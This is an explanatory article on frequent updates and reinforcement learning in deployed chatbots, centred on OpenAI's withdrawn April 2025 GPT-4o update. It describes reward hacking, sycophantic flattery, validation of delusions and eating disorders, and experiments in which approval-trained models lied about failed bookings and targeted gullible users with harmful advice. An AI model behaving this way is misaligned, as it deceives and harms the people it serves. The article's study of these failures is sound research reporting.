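# Frequent model updates, reinforcement learning and unexpected behaviour in deployed AI systems

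## How a deployed model is updated and what reinforcement learning does in the process

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The model is deployed once people outside the development team use it through a product, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. After deployment, companies retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and alter the software that runs it. Any such change that can affect the model's answers is an update. Some updates have changed a model's behaviour in ways that its developer neither intended nor noticed before release.

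Updates now come every few weeks or faster. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes between 22 January and 28 May 2026 to the company's Instant models, which handle everyday conversation in ChatGPT. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) adds a sixth, on 5 May, when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default. Some of these changes were small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the one of 10 February as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. Updates came faster in the autumn, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show new or revised models on six dates between 22 September and 26 October 2026. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has retrained a model on its live users about every five hours.

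### One update from start to finish

OpenAI and Meta have described the sequence in some detail. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It explains how those models change between big launches. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Both are companies' accounts of their own work.

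A deployed model starts as a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers seldom repeat pre-training for an update. Instead, they redo post-training, which covers all the training that follows. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, and each involved new post-training. Meta's team started from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the company's general models, which has 70 billion weights.

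Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. At OpenAI, people or existing models write the examples. Meta's team makes many of its examples from users' real conversations with the product. It takes a user's message, has a model write several replies, scores them automatically and keeps the best one if its score clears a threshold. The team rebuilds this set from the latest conversations for every version. It then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to make a small correction for urgent safety and style problems.

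The next step is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes from several sources, called reward signals. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users, and OpenAI gives each signal a weight. Developers often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into one candidate model, which can behave in ways that none of the separate tests revealed.

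The candidate then goes through safety checks and offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff also talk to it at length to judge how it feels in use. If it passes, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which assigns people at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta's team typically gives each version a tenth of the traffic for a week and measures how regularly people engage at all ("breadth") and how much they engage when they do ("depth"). Of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven did better than their baseline on both. The fourteenth version raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

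The company then releases the update to all users and monitors it. If something looks wrong, the company can roll the model back to an earlier version. OpenAI did this in June 2025 with o4-mini, a small reasoning model. It had deployed a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, to improve the length of answers. Less than a week later, it withdrew the checkpoint because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Pre-release tests had not revealed the problem, and the update's purpose gave no reason to expect it.

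### What the reward does to the weights

In RL, unlike in SFT, nobody supplies the right answer. The model produces its own answers, called sampled outputs, and learns only how well each one scored. Because human ratings are slow, expensive and inconsistent, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest systems. For code or mathematics, the score can instead come from a test that the answer passes or fails.

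The arithmetic behind all this is short. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives that answer, and R(x, y) for the reward. The average reward J is the sum, over every possible answer, of its probability times its reward. No computer could work through that sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π. As Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, shows, that substitution turns the sum into an average over answers that the current model actually gives:

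∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which to adjust all the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest, and E is the average over sampled outputs. The trainer samples a batch of answers, works out the adjustment that would make each one more likely, multiplies it by that answer's reward, and averages the results. Lambert describes the two parts of this product as the direction that makes the answer more probable and how good the answer was. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if its reward is negative.

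Suppose a model can reply to some prompt in only two ways, plainly or with flattery, and a single weight sets the probability p that it flatters. The expected push towards flattery at each training step is then p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same bonus to both replies changes nothing. A small difference is enough to change the model's behaviour, because training repeats the step thousands of times and the expected push is always in the same direction. When flattery is rare the push is weak, about 25 times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. RL therefore works fastest on habits the model already has, which is one reason the starting version matters.

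Hanada notes that the nudge for each answer is the same one that imitation training would apply, except that it is multiplied by the reward. The practical difference is in the source of the text. A developer can read the SFT examples before training begins, but in RL the version being trained produces the examples during training (on-policy data), and by default the developer sees their scores but not their content.

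The model therefore learns whatever correlates with the score. R is one number for a whole answer, and Lambert explains that several common algorithms give every part of the answer the same credit. If a reply solves the user's problem and closes with a compliment, both the solution and the compliment receive credit. If complimentary replies score slightly better on average, for whatever reason, compliments become more common. This can happen even if the trainer does not want it and the reward model contains nothing its makers would recognise as a preference for compliments.

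An update can also change the model's behaviour in situations other than the one in which the answer earned its score, because the gradient changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt. The formula doesn't determine how far a particular habit spreads, so that has to be tested. Trainers do have ways to limit how much the model changes. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the model's answers drift away from those it gave before RL, though Lambert observes that many projects which train models to reason have switched this penalty off. Another is to cap how much a single update can change the probability of an answer, at perhaps 20% in Hanada's example, but many capped updates can still add up to a large change.

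### Reward hacking

The standard illustration predates chatbots. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an RL agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect that aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

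The boat's behaviour is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was intended to measure. The agent had learned its task very well, since going in circles earned it more points than racing. According to Google DeepMind (2020), the targets were a "shaping" reward, an extra incentive meant to help an agent learn, and they changed which strategy was best.

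*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking more exactly. Under its definition, a system hacks its reward when it pursues a proxy for the true objective, chosen for a certain range of behaviour, and this makes it do worse at the true objective outside that range. This explains why a sensible reward can start to fail only after training has begun. The proxy may have tracked the objective well among the answers that earlier models gave, but training then produces kinds of answers that those models hardly ever gave.

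A product experiment at Meta shows the same thing happening in a chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the assistant's replies would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% with a weight of 0.1 and 2.8% with a weight of 0.3. The version with the heaviest weight said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was typing gibberish. The reward model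 was at least partly at fault, since it gave a high score to a farewell sent in reply to a greeting.

In the live A/B test, that version raised hearts by 28%, the best result of the three, because the test counted the same reaction that the training had rewarded. An A/B test can catch reward hacking only if it measures something other than the reward. The team found the farewells by examining the replies.

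In the CharacterFlywheel project, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to those of the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. As in the boat race, a high score did not mean that the model was doing what its developers wanted. Hanada attributes this problem to the fact that a reward model assigns a value to any string of words, although only a tiny fraction of strings make sense to people.

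### Kinds of update and ways of releasing them

RL changes a model's weights, but many updates do not. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Updates can also change the serving software and its settings. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning under two of its settings and, by mistake, under a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. Users who had chosen Extended therefore got less reasoning for more than three weeks, although OpenAI had not retrained the model. These kinds of update are hard to tell apart from outside the company. OpenAI's entry for the 10 February update describes better style and clearer answers but not what the company changed to produce them. A sudden change in a chatbot's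 manner is therefore only weak evidence on its own that RL was responsible.

People debating safety also tend to confuse two ways of releasing models. Iterative deployment means releasing successive versions and using what is learned from each to shape the next. CharacterFlywheel, for example, went through 15 versions, and each round after launch used a new set of user conversations. Staged release means giving one model to widening groups of users, or adding its capabilities step by step. OpenAI did this on a small scale with GPT-6, which it released to paying ChatGPT customers on 7 October 2026 and began releasing to free users a day later.

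A company can iterate on a model without releasing it in stages, and vice versa. It could ship a new version to everybody each week, or spend a year widening access to a model that it never retrains. Staged release limits how many people a fault reaches before somebody notices it, but only if the stages last long enough. A one-day gap contains only faults that show within a day. Iteration lets a developer correct faults in the next version, but a version trained on conversations with the last one can also inherit its faults. People disagree about whether staged release is an adequate safety practice, and evidence that iteration improves a product does not settle that question.

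The risks from frequent updating and from RL need separate treatment, even though many updates involve both. Frequent updating creates more opportunities for something to go wrong and may leave less time to examine each change. RL steadily pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A company could rewrite a system prompt every day without any RL, and a laboratory can train a model by RL and never release it. Cases of both kinds exist, so researchers can ask what each practice contributes by itself. The best-known failure, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, involved both.

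## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users excessively. This fault is known as sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company published a fuller post-mortem on 2 May. Nearly everything known about the training comes from those two posts, although journalists have since learned a good deal from employees about how the company chose this version.

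### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, without publishing a detailed list of changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company briefly described the model as better at science and mathematics, better at choosing when to save memories (notes about a user that carry over between conversations), and more active in guiding conversations towards "productive results". Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but he admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for heaping praise on someone.

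Complaints started immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". The exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When another user proposed selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and praised the user for having thought through production, safety and marketing. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the reply in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The user said that the model had also advised spending $30,000 on the plan.

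In a more worrying exchange, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. It offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. People posted the most striking answers they got, so these examples don't show how common such replies were.

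OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Altman said on Tuesday that free users already had the older model back and that paying users would have it later that day.

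The Sunday-night fix, a change to the system prompt, caused some confusion about what had gone wrong. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording before and after the change, which another user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one contained instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the old instruction seemed to be the cause. OpenAI later said that it was not, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the update had also given ChatGPT new weights. The new prompt reduced the flattery, but OpenAI still had to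 restore the old weights to remove the update's effect.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its post-mortem, OpenAI explained that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal to RL based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

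OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose that a model can answer a question candidly or with flattery. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary reward has the remaining weight, 1 − w, the totals are:

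candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two answers score equally when w is 0.375, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above that. Suppose approval starts with a weight of zero and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.2.

| Changes made | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
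| Either one alone | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Each team tests its own change, finds that the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, and reports no problem. When the company combines the two changes, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and flattering answers gradually replace candid ones as training continues. The primary reward still has 60% of the weight. Neither team changed it directly, but all the weight added to approval reduced its share. Each change on its own had cut the candid answer's lead from 0.30 to 0.14, which was a warning, but a test that only checks which answer scores higher would not have shown it.

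OpenAI has not published its real weights, and the update also included changes involving fresher data and memory. These are not rewards, so if they contributed, they must have acted in some other way. The company called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". A direct test would be to train the same model again without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, but OpenAI reported no such test in either post. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's account, but it also comes from inside the company.

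Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, which would plausibly explain why thumbs data has this effect. Someone who has just described their business plan has a personal stake in a reply that praises it and is not a neutral judge of that reply, as a paid rater would be.

The new signal cannot be the whole explanation, however. In a post that Willison preserved, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. That includes the version released in late March, before the update in which OpenAI says it introduced the thumbs reward. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. OpenAI said in its first statement that it uses them to teach its models, but Willison took the post-mortem to mean that they had never before influenced a model in this way. This surprised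 him because the company had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them earlier in another part of training.

An industry insider quoted on Sean Goedecke's blog offered a different explanation. Users took offence when a model described their personalities candidly, for example by telling them they had narcissistic tendencies, so developers trained the model to flatter them. If that is right, some of the flattery was deliberate and the April update only made it excessive. Goedecke found the explanation believable, but it rests on one person's remark. He asked o3, an OpenAI model that he understood had not had this training, for honest criticism of his personality, and was not very impressed by the results.

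### How the update passed its checks

The update went through all of OpenAI's checks. The offline tests, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good". None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made them part of the release process. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users seeking dangerous help. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but a model would not have failed them for overpraising a well-meaning user. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

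Sycophancy was already a known risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had described it in 2021 and that Anthropic, the rival that makes the chatbot Claude, had built a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the company's plain admission that it had run no tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI's engineers produced many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested those on some users. Four employees told the Times that the version that became the update, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

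User approval therefore served as a reward during training and then helped decide which of the finished candidates to release. That second step can produce sycophancy even without RL. If flattery brings people back, a company that picks the candidate people return to most will tend to pick one that flatters. The test was also unlikely to expose the fault, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, as in Meta's experiment with heart emojis.

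In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more. Even so, a rise in daily use is not reliable evidence that a model is good for its users. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, arguing that people return to a product they find useful.

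Only the least formal check, the hands-on testing that OpenAI calls a "vibe check", picked up the problem. Some testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times reports that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, according to a member of the team. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' account makes it much harder to dismiss the warning as vague.

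OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' unease, and has since called that decision "the wrong call".

The public noticed the flattery within a day or so. The A/B test had missed it, probably partly because the test added up separate reactions, and a single compliment can be pleasant to receive. The absurdity was easier to see once thousands of people could compare screenshots and realise that the model was calling everyone a genius. OpenAI expanded the release from a small test group to all its users in about a day, so by the time complaints had accumulated, it was too late to protect anyone by halting the rollout.

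### The promised reforms

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour, including personality, deception and made-up facts, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its offline and A/B tests generally
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch in an "alpha" phase
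- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback
- let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI has most clearly kept the last of these promises. By November 2025 customers could pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The company has also at least partly kept its promise to announce updates. It now lists even small changes in its release notes, but does not always explain what it altered, as with the update of 10 February 2026. The Times reported that work on sycophancy tests had begun before the April failure and that OpenAI decided to speed it up.

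It is harder to judge whether OpenAI now gives testers' doubts more weight, because outsiders learn that such doubts have stopped a launch only if OpenAI tells them. The commercial pressure that worked against them in April continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Users' daily return rate was one of the measures on which HH had beaten its rivals.

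Willison had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the post-mortem, which reminded him of engineers' reports after a service outage. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was less satisfied in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He thought OpenAI had learned too narrow a lesson, because it would now test for sycophancy but had no plan for the next fault that nobody had thought to test for. He wanted a test for every principle in the Model Spec, and he wanted the hands-on testers to be able to veto a launch. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch goes some way towards this, as he acknowledged, but management would still make the decision.

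Mowshowitz objected mainly that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He would let the company use them to assess a finished model but not to train it. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, similarly argued that a model that learns to cheat on a mathematics test gives wrong answers that look right, but one that learns to cheat on a reward from users will find ways to manipulate them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

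OpenAI argues for keeping the signal because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The two sides disagree more about whether a strong enough primary reward can control the side effects. The April update gives little reason to think it can, because OpenAI thought it had the balance right. Researchers have also tested this question directly by training models for user approval under controlled conditions.

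Mowshowitz's proposal would not have prevented everything that happened in April, because even if OpenAI had kept thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training, it would still have used them, along with daily return rates, to choose between candidate models.

### The harm that users and families allege

The rollback did not end the problem, because the restored version was sycophantic too. It was the late-March version, known internally as GG, and was one of "the last couple" of updates Altman had complained about. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* reported little evidence that the company had fixed anything.

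Some people came to believe extraordinary things while talking to ChatGPT that spring and summer. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These are only the cases reporters could find, so they do not give a rate, and with hundreds of millions of users, some crises would have coincided with ChatGPT use anyway. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking and may be especially vulnerable to constant validation.

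In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company has argued that Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. After the parents sued, OpenAI did acknowledge that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

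More lawsuits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to handle eight cases together. Five of the eight concern deaths, two of them of minors, according to the lawyers' breakdown quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependency, citing its memory, human-like manner, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

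The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on 3 February 2026. By then there were 12 cases. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a coordination trial judge could be appointed. He ruled only on how the courts will handle the claims, not on whether any of them is true. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that they all claim GPT-4o is a defective product.

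Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states have since filed their own suits. On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death in February. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days, encouraged her to hide it from her doctors, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the company had not yet answered in court, the allegations were unproven and contested, and the case would join the coordinated proceedings.

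Few of these claims depend on the withdrawn update, which was in general use for only about four days. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update was released, and Wan died more than nine months after the rollback. If the plaintiffs are right, the more serious harm came from versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered good enough to keep. The April version was so extreme that users protested within hours, but a milder form of the same fault drew less protest and remained in use for months.

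### Sycophancy in later models

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. Outside researchers found it safer. The children's media charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition, but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

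Those studies measured how the models respond to people in distress, which only partly overlaps with sycophancy. A model could handle a crisis well and still tell a healthy user that a bad business plan is brilliant. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Without the same figures for GPT-4o, these estimates cannot show whether the change of model helped.

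The quality that made GPT-5 safer also made it seem colder to some users, who disliked it and felt that they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company made ChatGPT friendlier again for those who wanted it. Any developer that tries to reduce sycophancy faces this problem, because many users will experience the correction as a decline in quality and give the model lower ratings.

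GPT-4o remained available after it stopped being the default. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to a notice collected on Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, developers would lose access on 16 February to chatgpt-4o-latest, the version they could build into their own products.

In 2026, Anthropic measured sycophancy more directly by examining conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison, an automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. Spirituality and relationships stood out from other subjects, with Claude being sycophantic in 38% and 25% of those conversations respectively. These figures cannot be compared with GPT-4o because they come from a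 different company's model and that company's own classifier. But they show that a year after the April update, even at a company that had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, the problem was still common in conversations where people are likely to care a great deal about the answer and cannot easily check it.

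## Experiments that reward a model for user approval or for passing tests

OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o at once in April 2025, so its account cannot show how much of the model's flattery came from rewarding user approval. Controlled experiments can separate such causes. Researchers take a model that behaves acceptably, train it on one reward, and compare its behaviour before and after. A better comparison is with a copy that went through the same training without the suspect reward. Several groups have run such experiments with rewards for approval from users or an audience and for passing automatic tests, both of which companies also use. This control makes the experiments less realistic, since most of the users are language models and the researchers deliberately left loopholes in many of the tests.

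### Rewarding approval from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn thumbs-up ratings. This small open model from Meta had already been through safety training. The team used four kinds of conversation. In the therapy conversations, users describe a temptation such as gambling or heavy drinking. In the booking conversations, they ask for a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking software always fails with an error that only the model can see. The other two kinds are about politics and about whether to try something harmful for the first time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, wrote about 128,000 opening situations so that none was repeated during training.

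Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies marked good more likely and replies marked bad less likely, without needing matched pairs of replies. The retrained model held the next batch of conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. A company that retrains its chatbot on users' ratings does much the same thing, but in this experiment approval was the only reward.

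Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In the therapy conversations, the model encouraged users to give in to their temptations. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks when people asked whether to try something risky, and it agreed with political opinions however extreme. Before training, the model had done almost none of this, except in some of the advice conversations. Training reinforced harmful replies that the model had first produced by chance. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, changed in the same way.

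In these runs every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, especially for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so they divided the therapy users into two groups, identified by notes attached to each conversation. Users described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded validation, and those described as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly.

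A little arithmetic explains why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that a fraction g of users give a harmful reply a points more than an honest one, and that everyone else gives it b points less. A model that cannot tell users apart gains from the harmful reply only if

ga > (1 − g)b

With g = 0.02, a would have to be more than 49 times as large as b. But a model that can recognise the susceptible users can give them the harmful reply and everyone else the honest one, so it gains a from the first group and loses nothing with the second. The size of g then affects how many examples the model has to learn from, but not which behaviour scores best.

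The model could also identify susceptible users without a description of their character. In one version, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit this faster than it had learned to exploit the notes about gullibility. In another, half the users were susceptible and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the rest of the conversation which users were susceptible. It made more mistakes, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. A commercial chatbot that remembers facts about its users has many more clues.

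Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are artificial. Real booking software usually works, and real people who take up a harmful habit do not reliably enjoy it and then rate the chatbot highly, as the simulated users in the advice conversations did. They set out to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how often it does. The 2% result supports that limited claim well, because it requires only that a few real users reward bad advice and can be identified.

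The speed and severity of the change are much less certain. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Simulated users may therefore also be easier to please than people. There is some evidence from people, however. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were not the models' users, but Williams and colleagues argue that users are easier to exploit, because a model usually has no information about a paid rater but can learn a lot about the person it is talking to.

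Meta's experiment with heart emojis balanced feedback from real users against other rewards, and the worst behaviour it produced was needless goodbyes. It may be a better guide to what a cautious company would see. However, the team was not looking for a small group of users whom the model treated differently, so the experiment does not rule out such targeting.

### Winning over buyers, voters and readers

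Chatbot users rate help they asked for, whereas an advertiser or a political campaign might train a model to influence its audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of such training on two open models with eight billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They had instructions to remain truthful.

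For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave their thoughts on both and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the RL formula given earlier, this amounts to a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, although they did not repeat the cycle with a new batch of choices. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of the messages. On average, this version won over more of the audience.

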